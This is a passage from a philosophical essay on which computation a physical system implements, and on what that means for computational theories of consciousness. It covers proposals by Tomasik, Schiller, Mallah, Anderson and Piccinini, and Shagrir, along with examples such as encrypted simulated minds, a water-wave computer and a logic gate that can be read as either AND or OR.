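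But it isn't clear what it would mean for a pain to have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Tomasik can say the weight expresses how much we should care, and he does use it to add up moral value across mappings. Realists like Johnson and McLean would want to know why the facts about suffering should follow 2⁻ᴷ instead of 3⁻ᴷ. A computationalist who is also a realist can point out that the mappings for rocks and laptops differ so much in complexity that any sensible formula will separate them. This is a good reply for rocks, but it doesn't help with a system whose mapping takes about as much work as the computation itself.

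### Can probability choose the computation?

Tomasik also considers a way to get the weights from probability theory. We pretend that a computation c, read through a mapping i, generated the physical system p, and ask how probable this is given what we observe. Bayes' theorem gives

P(c, i | p) ∝ P(p | c, i) × P(c, i).

The last factor, the prior probability, is higher for simple computations and mappings. The factor before it, the likelihood, is higher when the computation predicts more of the system's physical details. For example, knowing only that a memory cell holds a 0 doesn't tell us its exact voltage, so the likelihood is spread over all the voltages that count as 0. Tomasik hoped that the product would favor something between the trivial computations and a complete physical description.

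He then saw a problem with using the product, which is also how we would compare scientific theories. With enough data, it may favor the true laws of physics, with each physical state mapped to itself. Suppose the laws of physics take a million more bits to state than the program a laptop is running, but the program leaves a thousand bits of physical detail unexplained every second. Each unexplained bit halves the program's likelihood. After a thousand seconds the two products are equal, and after that the product for the laws of physics is higher. By this standard, every physical system, including the laptop, is computing its own physics.

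We could count only predictions about the memory's 0s and 1s and ignore the exact voltages. The program would then score much better, but we would have chosen the mapping's coarse-graining before asking which mapping is best. Tomasik admits that his proposal leads back to where he started. Still, the formula fails only as a way to find *the* computation of a system. If a system can perform several computations at once, it can be running a chess program even if the laws of physics score better.

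### A bucket that helps

Water can compute. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka put a transparent tank of water on an overhead projector and used four LEGO motors to make waves in it. They recorded the ripples with a camera and fed the images to a perceptron, a very simple classifier that multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold.

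One of their tasks was XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A perceptron can't do this alone. It outputs 1 only when the sum of its inputs, weighted by w₁ and w₂, is greater than a threshold θ. Two 0s should give 0, so θ can't be negative. Each input by itself should give 1, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than θ too, and two 1s give 1 when they should give 0. With the water, the perceptron solved the problem, because interfering waves combine the inputs in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

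They also converted recordings of someone saying "zero" and "one" into motor frequencies and fed these to the system. The perceptron reached about 99% accuracy, compared with 75% on the raw recordings. These figures are for the recordings it had trained on, so they don't show how well it would do on new ones. The Conversation's *Researchers built an analogue computer that uses water waves* describes a later machine that uses waves to forecast chaotic sequences of events.

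By Aaronson's standard, the water in the tank does part of the computing, because the translator is too weak to solve XOR without it. But this result depends on which translator we choose. A laptop could solve XOR by itself, so the water would add nothing. This doesn't threaten Aaronson's conjecture about waterfalls and chess, but it suggests that his test is better at measuring how much a system contributes than at dividing systems into those that compute and those that don't.

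### A computation with a lost key

Encryption seems to cause the opposite problem, where the computation is real but nobody could carry out the mapping in practice. *Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. Decrypting the result with the right key gives the same answer as running the program on the original data. Without the key, we see only random-looking strings. Johnson's *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* quotes Aaronson on a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker, in which we encrypt a simulation of your brain this way and hide the only key in another galaxy. Aaronson asks whether the computer would still be "silently producing your consciousness".

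The blogger jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that a homomorphically encrypted simulation of a mind would probably be conscious, if ordinary computer simulations can be. When the key is next to the computer, the encryption is only one more layer of software, and it would be odd if it removed the experience. Moving the key one centimeter further away shouldn't matter, and by repeating this we can move it a light-year away. Destroying it there shouldn't matter either, because a mind can't depend on a distant event that has no effect on it.

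The paper *When does a physical system compute?* (2013) defends a conflicting definition, on which a physical system computes only if something decodes its result. Without decoding, the system is not computing, even though it changes in exactly the same way. If experience depended on computation in this sense, losing the last key could end an experience without changing anything in the computer. jessicata avoids this consequence, but has to accept that even someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe couldn't find the encrypted mind in any reasonable time.

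jessicata infers that the mind knows something beyond what anyone could efficiently work out from physics, and that either minds exceed reality or reality exceeds physics. A commenter objected that we might not be able to reconstruct the appearance of a rainbow efficiently from the state of every molecule either, and nobody thinks that rainbows exceed physics. jessicata replied that it isn't clear the rainbow is computationally hard in the same way. But the objection doesn't depend on how hard the rainbow is. Physics can determine a fact that we are unable to calculate.

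The encrypted brain can pass a limit on the mapping's length and running time even after we destroy the key. Finding the mapping without the key would take impossibly long, but a mapping that already contains the key is quick to carry out. The key also adds little length, since even a million bits would be tiny compared with the 10¹⁵ bits of the clock's table. And the mapping, as a function, exists whether or not anyone has a copy of the key. However, this means that we can't always apply the standard in practice, because a computer might be running a mind that no one could ever detect.

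### One ciphertext, two messages

In a small example of homomorphic encryption, two mappings that are both short and easy to compute give different results. Wegloop and Vach (2020), in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, encrypt each bit as an ordinary number and decrypt it by dividing by a prime number, the key, and taking the remainder. With the keys 3 and 5, four numbers cover every combination of the bit that one key gives and the bit that the other gives.

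| Encrypted number | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

So one encrypted file can contain two unrelated messages, and the computer can process it without either key. To compute "x and y", it multiplies the two numbers. With key 3, 10 and 16 both stand for 1, and their product, 160, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. With key 5, they stand for 0 and 1, and 160 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 5. In a longer example, Wegloop and Vach put nine numbers through a small circuit and get −1,223,600,000, which decrypts to 1 with key 3 and to 0 with key 5. They admit that the scheme may not be secure, but their argument doesn't depend on its security.

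Suppose the program simulates a person. With one key, the input is a video of someone asking the person's name, and with the other it is a video of a cat playing with yarn. If the same behavior always means the same experience, the run produces both the experience of hearing the question and the experience of watching the cat. But Wegloop and Vach assume that a single run produces at most one experience, so they conclude that it's impossible to simulate consciousness.

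A computationalist can reply that the run produces both. Only the remainders matter, so we could replace each number with its remainder on division by 15, which determines its remainders on division by 3 and by 5. The computer is in effect running the same program on two inputs side by side.

Wegloop and Vach reject this reply because they think it implies that experiences occur nearly everywhere. Their example is a shaken box of sand. We choose n yes-or-no facts about the grains whose initial values match an input file, then wait until the same facts match the output file. They calculate that if there are at least 2n facts to choose from, the expected wait becomes very short as n grows.

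But the mapping has to specify which facts we chose. Specifying a choice of n facts out of 2n takes nearly 2n bits, or about 1,994 bits when n is 1,000, and ordering them takes more. The output file is only 1,000 bits long, so writing out the answer would be shorter. The rule "divide by 3 and take the remainder", by contrast, is the same few words however long the file is. A limit on the length of the mapping therefore lets a computationalist accept both readings of the encrypted file without accepting the mapping for the sand.

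## Can physical structure fix which computation is performed?

We can judge a mapping by what the physical states that share a label have in common, instead of by the mapping's length. For a lamp, "off" covers many exact states that have something in common, whereas Putnam's state *a* covers whatever the rock was doing in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes. If physics determines which exact states belong together, computationalists have a standard that doesn't depend on an interpreter, a programming language or a cut-off.

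### Similar states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock in the early morning sun, which warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1, so under the simple mapping account it implements an automaton that alternates between two states.

Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes that the exact physical states that realize one computational state must be physically similar. The rock fails this test because its state at T is more similar to its state at T+1, which has a different label, than to its state at T+2, which has the same label. A laptop's circuits pass because two low voltages are more alike than a low one and a high one. Curtis-Trudel notes that present-day digital circuits distinguish a low state at about 0 volts from a high state at about 2 or 3 volts.

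The similarity requirement assumes there is a fact about which states are similar and in what respect. A warm memory cell and a cold one can both hold a 1, so we have to compare their voltages and ignore their temperatures. Similarity also allows many groupings. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a model of a galaxy or a brain can divide it into larger or smaller regions and use longer or shorter time steps, and none of these choices is contrived. So the requirement doesn't select one computation, but it does exclude Putnam's mapping for the rock. Godfrey-Smith suggests combining it with Chalmers's requirements of causal connection and separate parts.

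Functionalists have a reason to distrust natural groupings, because they want their theory to allow that creatures with very different bodies can feel pain. In a passage Schiller quotes in *The Swapping Constraint*, Godfrey-Smith grants that functionalists often want the mapping to be undemanding for this reason.

The requirement only compares states of one system, so it is less biased than it looks. A neuron's firing has to resemble that neuron's firing at other times, but not a high voltage in a laptop. But suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip. The chip's signals are physically different from the neuron's, although they affect the neighboring neurons in the same way. Computationalists want to give both the same label, so they have to define similarity by effects instead of materials.

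### Swapping one state for another

Schiller offers a test of this kind. He first rejects requiring states to be identical in every microscopic detail, because then nothing would count as a computer. He also rejects requiring only that they share a label, because then every gerrymandered mapping would pass.

His example is a drinks machine that Godfrey-Smith describes as an automaton. A Coke costs 15 cents, and the machine accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins.

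| Credit | Coin | New credit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5¢ | 5¢ | nothing |
| none | 10¢ | 10¢ | nothing |
| 5¢ | 5¢ | 10¢ | nothing |
| 5¢ | 10¢ | none | Coke |
| 10¢ | 5¢ | none | Coke |
| 10¢ | 10¢ | none | Coke and 5¢ |

Godfrey-Smith argues that a bucket of water could implement this automaton with suitable equipment around it. We drop each coin into the water the same way. Each coin puts the water into a new physical state, and the ripples disturb the air above in a way that depends on all the coins so far. An output device recognizes each disturbance and delivers nothing, a Coke, or a Coke and change. Up to three coins can lead to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 states of the water, including the initial one, and each further coin roughly doubles the number.

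The water after a 10-cent and a 5-cent coin is supposed to mean "no credit", and so is the water after three 5-cent coins. Schiller holds that two physical states implement the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing how the system behaves afterwards. Swapping such states makes no difference in an ordinary vending machine, but in the bucket the next coin would cause different ripples, and we would have to adjust the output device before it delivered the right thing again. So by Schiller's criterion, the two states of the water don't implement the same computational state.

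A laptop passes if we can exchange a cell at 2.9 volts for one at 3.1 volts and the program continues as before. The neuron and the chip also pass, which answers the worry about physical bias. Putnam's rock fails because his labels cover only the states the rock actually went through, and a swap would probably lead to states with no label. But the rock in the sun might pass. If we label every even temperature 0 and every odd one 1, a rock that started at T+2 instead of T would still alternate, provided the sun kept warming it by one degree per step. This is a minor problem, since an automaton that only alternates is far too simple to be a mind.

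The test assumes there are facts about what would happen in swaps that never take place. Anyone who agrees with Bishop and Maudlin that idle machinery can't affect experience will object that unperformed swaps can't affect it either.

### A scale that finds prime numbers

Mallah restricts what can be inferred from the physical states behind a label. He describes a false implementation that satisfies Chalmers's requirement of separate regions. Take a weighing scale and eight weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 grams, each with its own place on the scale. Every combination of weights gives a different total from 0 to 255. We treat each weight as a binary digit and label the pointer's position 1 if the total is prime and 0 if it isn't. The scale then seems to test whether a number is prime, and it would give the right answer for any input. We can even decide separately for each digit whether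 a weight's presence means 1 or 0, so an empty scale could "compute" that 17 is prime.

The scale only adds weights, and the labels do the rest. To block this, Mallah proposes two rules for computations with several components:

- The physical state behind a component's present value must not reveal the earlier values that determined it, except as far as the present value itself reveals them.
- The physical state behind one component must not reveal the present values of the others.

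The scale breaks the first rule, because we can tell from a pointer at 17 grams exactly which weights are on the scale, while the label "prime" leaves 54 possibilities. The second rule prevents us from using a knob with 256 positions as eight binary digits, because anyone who knew the knob's position would know all eight. Clocks and dials also break this rule, since anyone who knew their combined state would know every component's value, now and one step earlier. A rock fails for the same reason if we use its complete state for every component.

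Mallah accepts that a steadily advancing clock implements a one-bit oscillator, so he would presumably accept the rock in the sun as an alternating automaton. He considers this harmless because the oscillator's value can't serve as an input to a more complicated computation unless something in the system really goes back and forth.

Applied strictly, the rules could exclude real computers. A memory cell that has just switched from low to high might have a slightly lower voltage than one that has been high for some time, so its exact voltage would reveal its past. Mallah allows us to sort the voltages into ranges that don't overlap, treat each range as a single value, and only then apply the rules. The rules would still exclude the scale, because the primes are scattered among the other numbers and we would need many small ranges, which would still reveal too much. But the relaxation makes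 sense only if nearby voltages belong together, so it relies on a modest version of Godfrey-Smith's similarity.

The second rule is also too strict for some systems with more structure. If exactly one cell of a grid is lit, for example, that cell's row number and column number both depend on the whole grid, so neither seems independent of the other. Mallah lets them count as independent because rearranging the rows would leave the column number unchanged. He relies on the labels the physical variables already have, and he assumes that every physical system has a fixed structure of variables, such as the positions and velocities of particles in classical mechanics. Unlike Chalmers, he doesn't mention regions of space in the definition itself, because he thinks a mathematical notion shouldn't depend on the physics of our universe.

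### The same information, no more and no less

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini use a similar idea in their book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Kersten (2026), in a review titled *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, sets out their four criteria:

- Physical states or forces map to the computation's inputs, states and outputs.
- Every transition in the computation corresponds to a lawful physical change.
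- The physical states carry the same amount of information about the course of the computation as the computational states they map to. Anderson and Piccinini call this *physical-computational equivalence*.
- An agent could use the system to compute.

A description is "weak" if it meets the first two criteria, "robust" if it meets the first three, and "strong" if it meets all four. On the robust mapping account, a system implements a computation if the description is at least robust. Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, say that equivalence filters out the arbitrary groupings that triviality arguments depend on.

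The rock in the sun fails this test. In the run 0, 1, 0, 1, the state 0 occurs twice, and we can tell which occurrence it is from the rock's temperature but not from the state alone. If the two occurrences are equally likely, the temperature carries one bit too many. A tape recorder fails as a parity machine for the same reason, since we can recover every earlier state from a tape that contains 1, 0, 1, 1, but not from the state "Odd". Kersten reports that Anderson and Piccinini reject a construction modeled on Chalmers's because it supports only a weak description.

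A physical state can also carry too little information. Suppose a label covers a voltage halfway between low and high that sometimes settles low and sometimes high. Knowing this voltage tells us less about the next step than the label is supposed to. The circuits in a well-made laptop pass this test because every voltage in the high range has the same consequences for the program.

The fourth criterion resembles Aaronson's test for the waterfall. In *Mapping Robustly, Mechanisms Out*, their reply to Miłkowski's commentary, Anderson and Piccinini explain that the system itself must do all the computational work, not the devices that encode its inputs or read its outputs. But the system doesn't have to be usable. Even one too large for any conceivable agent to use could still perform a computation robustly. This helps a theory of minds, because a brain needs no user.

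Anderson and Piccinini argue that cognition involves robust computation, but that consciousness most likely also involves physical qualities, which computation leaves out. They therefore don't offer their account as a defense of computational sufficiency. Kersten finds their argument against the computational view hasty, because saying that consciousness isn't what we take it to be is different from denying that it exists. A computationalist can accept Anderson and Piccinini's criteria for implementation without accepting their view of consciousness.

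### Which physical details count?

The lamp from the first section shows a difficulty with the equivalence criterion. We mapped "off" to Even, whether the bulb was cold or still warm. But we can tell from a warm bulb that the lamp was on recently, and we can't tell that from Even. Under this criterion, the lamp implements the parity machine if its physical state includes only whether it is on, but not if that state also includes the bulb's temperature.

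Laptops have the same problem, because the charge left in the battery suggests how long a program has been running. If Putnam is right that no ordinary system is ever in the same complete state twice, a laptop's complete state always identifies the exact moment in the run. The criterion would then exclude every laptop if it were applied to complete states.

Anderson and Piccinini avoid this result by allowing some of a system's degrees of freedom (the independent ways it can vary) to be irrelevant to a computation. They can then also say that one system performs several computations at once, if one computation is embedded in another and each meets the criterion. But a critic could treat the rock the same way, counting only whether its temperature in whole degrees is even or odd as relevant. An even temperature would then carry exactly as much information as the label 0.

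Miłkowski finds attempts to gerrymander the irrelevant states unpromising, because leaving states out could disrupt the match in information. In this example, though, the match looks perfect, and to exclude it we have to deny that "evenness of temperature" is a genuine physical variable. Curtis-Trudel observes that any account of labeling needs a background theory, such as electromagnetism, to specify the system's physical states before we group them. So the robust mapping account seems to assume natural variables, much as Godfrey-Smith assumes natural groupings. This is a small assumption for anyone who thinks physics has already discovered that charge and temperature are more basic than quantities we make up, and it leaves open which materials can have minds.

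Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman's proposal, which Johnson mentioned in the forum discussion, faces a similar question. It compares every path a system could take through its possible states (its space of trajectories) with every path open to the computation, instead of pairing one run of each. A natural way to make this precise is to require the paths to branch and merge in the same places. In ten steps, a parity machine can receive 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different input sequences, but it always ends in one of two states, so its paths merge repeatedly. The paths of a tape recorder never merge, and Putnam's mapping for the rock gives only one path to compare.

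A laptop's memory passes this test, because two runs merge when the program overwrites the only value in which they differ. But if the laws of physics are reversible, the complete states of the laptop and its surroundings never merge, and traces of the old value leave the laptop as heat. So we have to decide which variables define the physical space before we can compare the two spaces. Like counterfactual robustness, the proposal also depends on paths that the system never takes.

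### What the parts are for

Piccinini's earlier work contains a way to decide which details matter. According to his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood. The system's function is to process certain physical variables, such as voltages, by a rule that depends only on differences along particular dimensions. A laptop's circuits have the function of responding to voltage, so we can ignore their color and weight. A rock's parts aren't organized to perform any function, so the rock doesn't compute.

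The mechanistic account also explains mistakes. On this account, a damaged calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 has failed to add, whereas on a simple mapping account it has successfully computed some other function. Kersten wonders whether the robust mapping account makes the mechanistic one obsolete. Anderson and Piccinini consider the two compatible and describe one of their requirements, a distinct physical state for each value of each variable, as essentially mechanistic.

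The mechanistic account of computation requires *medium independence*, the idea that a computing mechanism's rule depends on only a few physical properties, so that many materials could follow it. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, argues that this requirement has two possible readings and that neither works.

We might decide whether a system computes by checking which properties its rules depend on. A cylinder lock turns only if the notches on a key push its pins to the right heights. The key's color and temperature don't matter, and it can be made of any suitably rigid material, so the lock's rule is medium-independent. Checking the heights is also the lock's function, so by this test the lock computes, as do lawn sprinklers, elevators and torque wrenches. Alternatively, we might call a rule medium-independent because of how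 it is defined. The rules of an abstract automaton are defined without reference to anything physical, and engineers build laptops to follow them. But neurons don't come with definitions, and if we stipulate one for them, we have assumed that the brain computes instead of finding out.

Maley also rejects an argument by Piccinini and Sonya Bahar, who pointed out that a silicon circuit could produce the same sequences of electrical spikes as a neuron. Maley replies that we can make corkscrews in many ways too, and Piccinini himself says that corkscrews depend on their medium.

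This dilemma is a serious problem for Piccinini, who wants his account not to count the wrong things as computing, but it matters less for computationalism about minds. A computationalist can choose the first reading and accept that a lock computes whether a key fits, because no one thinks that this computation is enough for a mind. The computationalist mainly needs to exclude the rock and the shaken popcorn, and the first reading still does.

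Miłkowski doubts that medium independence distinguishes computing from other physical processes. When two molecules of hydrogen react with one of oxygen, the three molecules have 18 degrees of freedom in total, as do the two water molecules they form. He argues that we can explain the explosion by describing how energy moves among these degrees of freedom, which is also how Piccinini describes computing. One possible reply is that an explosion has to release heat, but a computer could go through the same abstract pattern without exploding, just as another system could perform a stomach's computation without digesting anything.

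### Functions and the past

If a part's function depends on what someone designed it for or why it evolved, then what a system computes depends on its history. Suppose an exact duplicate of your brain came together by chance. If functions depend only on history, its parts would have none, so it would perform no computation. According to computationalism, it would then feel no pain, even if it were in the same physical state as your brain during a toothache. This is at least as hard to accept as Bishop's and Maudlin's cases, in which an unused branch determines whether a system has experiences.

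A defender can base functions on what the parts do now. Your heart's function is to pump blood because this keeps you alive, and the same would be true of your duplicate's heart. This works for living bodies, but it is less clear how it applies to a simulated person in a closed room, who isn't alive in the ordinary sense and whose functions may depend on what the programmers wanted.

People who have lost a limb sometimes feel pain in it, perhaps because part of the nervous system is malfunctioning. If pain consists in performing a computation, and a malfunctioning mechanism fails to perform its computation, computationalists also need to explain why a malfunction can hurt. They might say that another part of the brain is performing the pain computation correctly. Or they might use functions to identify the relevant variables, but then count whatever the system does with them, including its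 errors, as the computation. The second reply gives up the mechanistic account's explanation of mistakes.

### Labels chosen in context

Curtis-Trudel thinks we can choose labels for good reasons without a single physical criterion. He calls a way of regarding a system a *labeling scheme*. It consists of a grouping function, which sorts exact physical states into types, and an assignment function, which gives each type a mathematical value, such as 0 or 1.

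For a laptop, the engineers' goals provide the reasons for choosing one grouping of physical states over another. They designed the circuits to have two stable ranges of voltage, and other groupings would make the machine less reliable or less useful for solving problems. For a brain, scientists have to find a good scheme empirically. A scheme for the visual system has to fit what we know about the brain's structure and help explain how light on the retina leads someone to grasp an object correctly. If several schemes fit the evidence, scientists may choose one because it is familiar or elegant.

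Curtis-Trudel doesn't rule out Putnam's rock. Under Putnam's labels, we can correctly predict that the rock will be in state A after state B. He accepts this description as true but uninteresting. He doubts any general rule for choosing labelling schemes would be informative, and he doesn't say whether the good schemes are privileged in any deeper sense.

Questions about suffering depend on that deeper sense. A neuroscientist may prefer one grouping because it leads to successful predictions of previously unnoticed behavior. If the predictions succeed because the grouping matches a structure that was already in the brain, context explains how we find the right grouping, and something like the robust mapping account explains what makes it right. If there is no such structure, whether the brain is in pain could depend on which model scientists find convenient.

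In *Grounded Computation & Consciousness*, Ryan Williams (2024) also separates the grouping of physical states from the assignment of symbols. His six conditions for implementation include that every computational state and transition must have a physical counterpart, and that small disturbances must not change the mapping, though he defines "small" only informally. Even under these conditions, he finds that one system can have several computational descriptions, and he argues that consciousness depends on what the system is made of.

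Physical criteria help more with grouping physical states than with assigning digits to the groups. They give us a reason to group 2.9 and 3.1 volts together, separately from 0 volts, but no reason to call the high voltage 1 instead of 0. Curtis-Trudel notes that some early electronic computers used the high voltage for 0.

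## What if an ordinary computer performs several computations at once?

Physical restrictions on mappings may rule out the rock and the popcorn but still allow several computational interpretations of one small circuit. This is called computational indeterminacy, and it remains even if universal implementation is false. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf argue that, except in special cases, a system's physical behavior does not determine which function it computes. They advise caution about claims that a particular group of neurons computes a particular function.

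*The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) defines indeterminacy as a case in which a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact of the matter about which it actually computes. A computationalist can accept the first condition without the second. We can check that a circuit fits several functions by measuring it. Whether anything determines which one it "actually" computes is a philosophical question, and someone who thinks the circuit computes all of them will say there is no single function to identify.

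### A gate with two names

A logic gate is a small circuit that turns binary inputs into a binary output. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
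| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column is the table for AND and the fourth is the table for OR. Both readings put the same voltages together, and they differ only in which digit each group gets. If σ swaps 0 and 1, then

σ(x AND y) = σ(x) OR σ(y),

so this is only a renaming, as in McCabe's three-bit example.

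Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, call this *interpretative* indeterminacy and show that it extends beyond 0s and 1s. A device that adds 2 and 3 to get 5 also multiplies 4 by 8 to get 32, if we read every number x as 2ˣ. People long used slide rules to multiply this way. The user adds two lengths, and because the scale is logarithmic, the total gives the product.

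### A gate with three voltage ranges

Shagrir describes a gate whose voltages fall into a low range (0 to 2.5 volts), a middle range (2.5 to 5) or a high range (5 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and otherwise in the middle.

| | Second input low | Second input middle | Second input high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First input low** | low | middle | middle |
| **First input middle** | middle | middle | middle |
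| **First input high** | middle | middle | high |

If we call both the low and middle ranges 0, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so we have an AND gate. If we instead call both the middle and high ranges 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so we have an OR gate.

The two readings use different coarse-grainings, though 1 stands for the higher voltages in both. On the first reading 3 volts belongs with 1 volt, and on the second it belongs with 7 volts. Renaming the groups can't make this change, because it never moves a physical state from one group to another.

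Papayannopoulos and his co-authors describe a gate that shows the two cases are different, even though renaming also turns AND into OR. Its output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both inputs are low, and otherwise in the middle. If the middle range is grouped with the low one, this is an XOR gate. If it is grouped with the high one, this is an OR gate. XOR gives 1 for two of the four input pairs and OR gives 1 for three, and swapping digits can't turn an even split into an uneven one. They call this *functional* indeterminacy.

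Each grouping puts neighboring voltages together and uses one cut-off (5 volts or 2.5 volts) for every input and output, so neither is gerrymandered. With either cut-off, the gate would also respond correctly to inputs it never receives, so both readings satisfy Chalmers's strong conditionals. Shagrir accepts Godfrey-Smith's similarity requirement but points out that it doesn't exclude either reading.

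### Building two automata into one circuit

In his 2012 paper, Shagrir uses gates like these as building blocks. He adds a second gate whose output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and otherwise in the middle. This gate is an AND gate whichever cut-off is used. But if both inputs are at 3 volts, the output is also about 3 volts, so the same physical event is 0, 0 → 0 with one cut-off and 1, 1 → 1 with the other.

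Now we connect four gates in a row, alternating the second kind with the first. With the 5-volt cut-off, the chain performs AND four times. With the 2.5-volt cut-off, it performs AND, OR, AND, OR. Each cut-off applies to the whole chain, so we aren't choosing the labels gate by gate to get the result we want.

Shagrir concludes that someone could build a system that implements two different complex automata at once, each with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory. The equal size matters because everyone agrees that a complicated automaton often contains simpler ones. Shagrir also agrees with Chalmers that very few systems implement an automaton complicated enough for a mind. He claims only that the laws of nature allow a system that implements two such automata, and that the leading theories of implementation don't rule it out.

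Shagrir says he has no mathematical proof, and the step from four gates to a mind is harder than it looks. Any voltage that counts as 1 with the 5-volt cut-off also counts as 1 with the 2.5-volt cut-off, so the two computations aren't independent. An inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, can't work on both readings. An input of 3 volts counts as 0 with the higher cut-off and 1 with the lower one, so the output would have to be more than 5 volts to be right on the first reading and less than 2.5 volts to be right on the second. One of Shagrir's examples has a related fault. He intends a gate to be XOR with the higher cut-off and NAND (AND with its output inverted) with the lower one. But two inputs of 3 volts produce an output between the cut-offs, which counts as 1, 1 → 1 on the NAND reading and should be 1, 1 → 0.

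We could make the computations independent by using four voltage ranges to stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Any two gates would then fit into one circuit, with one acting on the first bits and the other on the second. But the second bit is 0 in the first and third ranges and 1 in the second and fourth, so we would be grouping voltages that aren't adjacent, which Godfrey-Smith's requirement would probably exclude. Alternatively, the voltage could carry one bit and the signal's frequency the other. Both groupings would then be natural, but the system would be more like two computers sharing wires, and it would be less surprising if it had two minds.

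### Two minds in one system

If computational sufficiency is true and a system implements two automata that are each enough for a mind, the system has two minds. The automata are different in one version of Shagrir's case, and in another they are the same automaton in two different states, so that one mind sees a ball that is red all over while the other sees one that is blue all over. As with two minds in the popcorn, having both minds in one system isn't a contradiction, and neither has to know about the other.

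Chalmers had already accepted this possibility. In a passage Shagrir quotes, Chalmers says that "a given physical hunk of matter can be associated with more than one mind", and suggests that a powerful future computer running two AI programs might be an example. Shagrir thinks the problem is more serious than Chalmers admits. His companion paper, *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), presents three challenges to computational sufficiency.

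One of them is epistemological. Shagrir calls the additional minds deluded and epiphenomenal (without effects of their own). Suppose an arm moves only when its motor receives more than 5 volts. A mind that exists on the reading that sets the threshold at 2.5 volts might send the command "raise the arm" at 3 volts, but the arm would not move.

The two minds also challenge *supervenience*, the principle that there can be no mental difference without a physical one, because they differ although they share all their physical parts. A computationalist can answer that the principle applies to the whole system, and that an exact physical duplicate would have the same two minds. This saves the principle as stated, but Shagrir doubts that the mental facts would still *depend* on the physical ones in the way the principle is meant to express.

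Finally, Shagrir argues that sufficiency would no longer give the computational study of the mind the foundation Chalmers wanted. Even if a cognitive scientist found the computation that explains everything a person says and does, the explanation might leave out another mind in the same brain.

### System boundaries, inputs and meanings

We have to choose more than voltage ranges. In *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, Percy (2024) identifies three kinds of arbitrariness in saying which algorithm a physical structure implements.

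Percy argues that physics doesn't determine where one computer stops, because everything is physically connected to its surroundings. Suppose a laptop displays a math question, and a robot reads the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud to a blind user. For the user, the laptop and the robot are one computer. The two machines work by different physical means, but that doesn't necessarily make them separate computers, since a single laptop can also combine electrical, magnetic and optical parts.

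Percy also considers how the choice of inputs and outputs affects which computation we find. The half adder from the popcorn discussion is an XOR gate if we look only at its ones digit, an AND gate if we look only at its twos digit, and an adder if we look at both. A grandfather clock divides half a day into twelve equal parts if we watch the hour hand pass the numbers, and into eleven if we watch for the two hands to overlap. We could avoid choosing by considering all inputs and outputs together, but Percy replies that there may be too many to consider in practice, and that some computations appear only when we ignore some of them.

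The remaining choice is what the states mean, as with McCabe's bits. Percy also puts the three-range gate in this category, because its internal mechanism stays the same however we group its voltages. He concludes that this kind of arbitrariness doesn't undermine theories based on causal structure. That is true when only the labels change, but XOR and OR have different structures, so these theories still need a rule for which grouping of the voltages counts.

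Percy derives a *trilemma* from the three kinds of arbitrariness. Computational theories of consciousness are attractive partly because they have *causal relevance* (the computation makes a difference to what the system does), *substrate neutrality* (any suitable material will do) and *assignment discrimination* (only a modest share of physical things are conscious). He argues that each theory he examines is under pressure to weaken at least one of these.

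To solve the boundary problem, for example, we could look for a sharp physical boundary around each mind, perhaps in the shape of an electromagnetic field. But then a machine that performed the right computation without such a field would have no mind, so having a mind would depend on the material as well as the computation. We could instead accept every boundary, but then your brain together with a nearby river, or with any other part of its surroundings, would also perform your brain's computation. The account would then discriminate little between systems. Integrated information theory, a rival account of consciousness, keeps only the "most conscious" of several overlapping systems. Percy objects that being the most conscious system has no effects beyond those the parts already have, so this solution does worse on causal relevance.

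The argument about the river seems to count one run of a computation twice. The larger system performs your brain's computation only because your brain does, so this needn't be a second run. A person in Paris is also in France, but we don't count two people. If each run of the computation produces one mind, however many boundaries we draw around it, including the river adds no minds. This reply doesn't help with the three-range gates, whose two readings are different computations. It also needs a rule for when two descriptions are about the same run.

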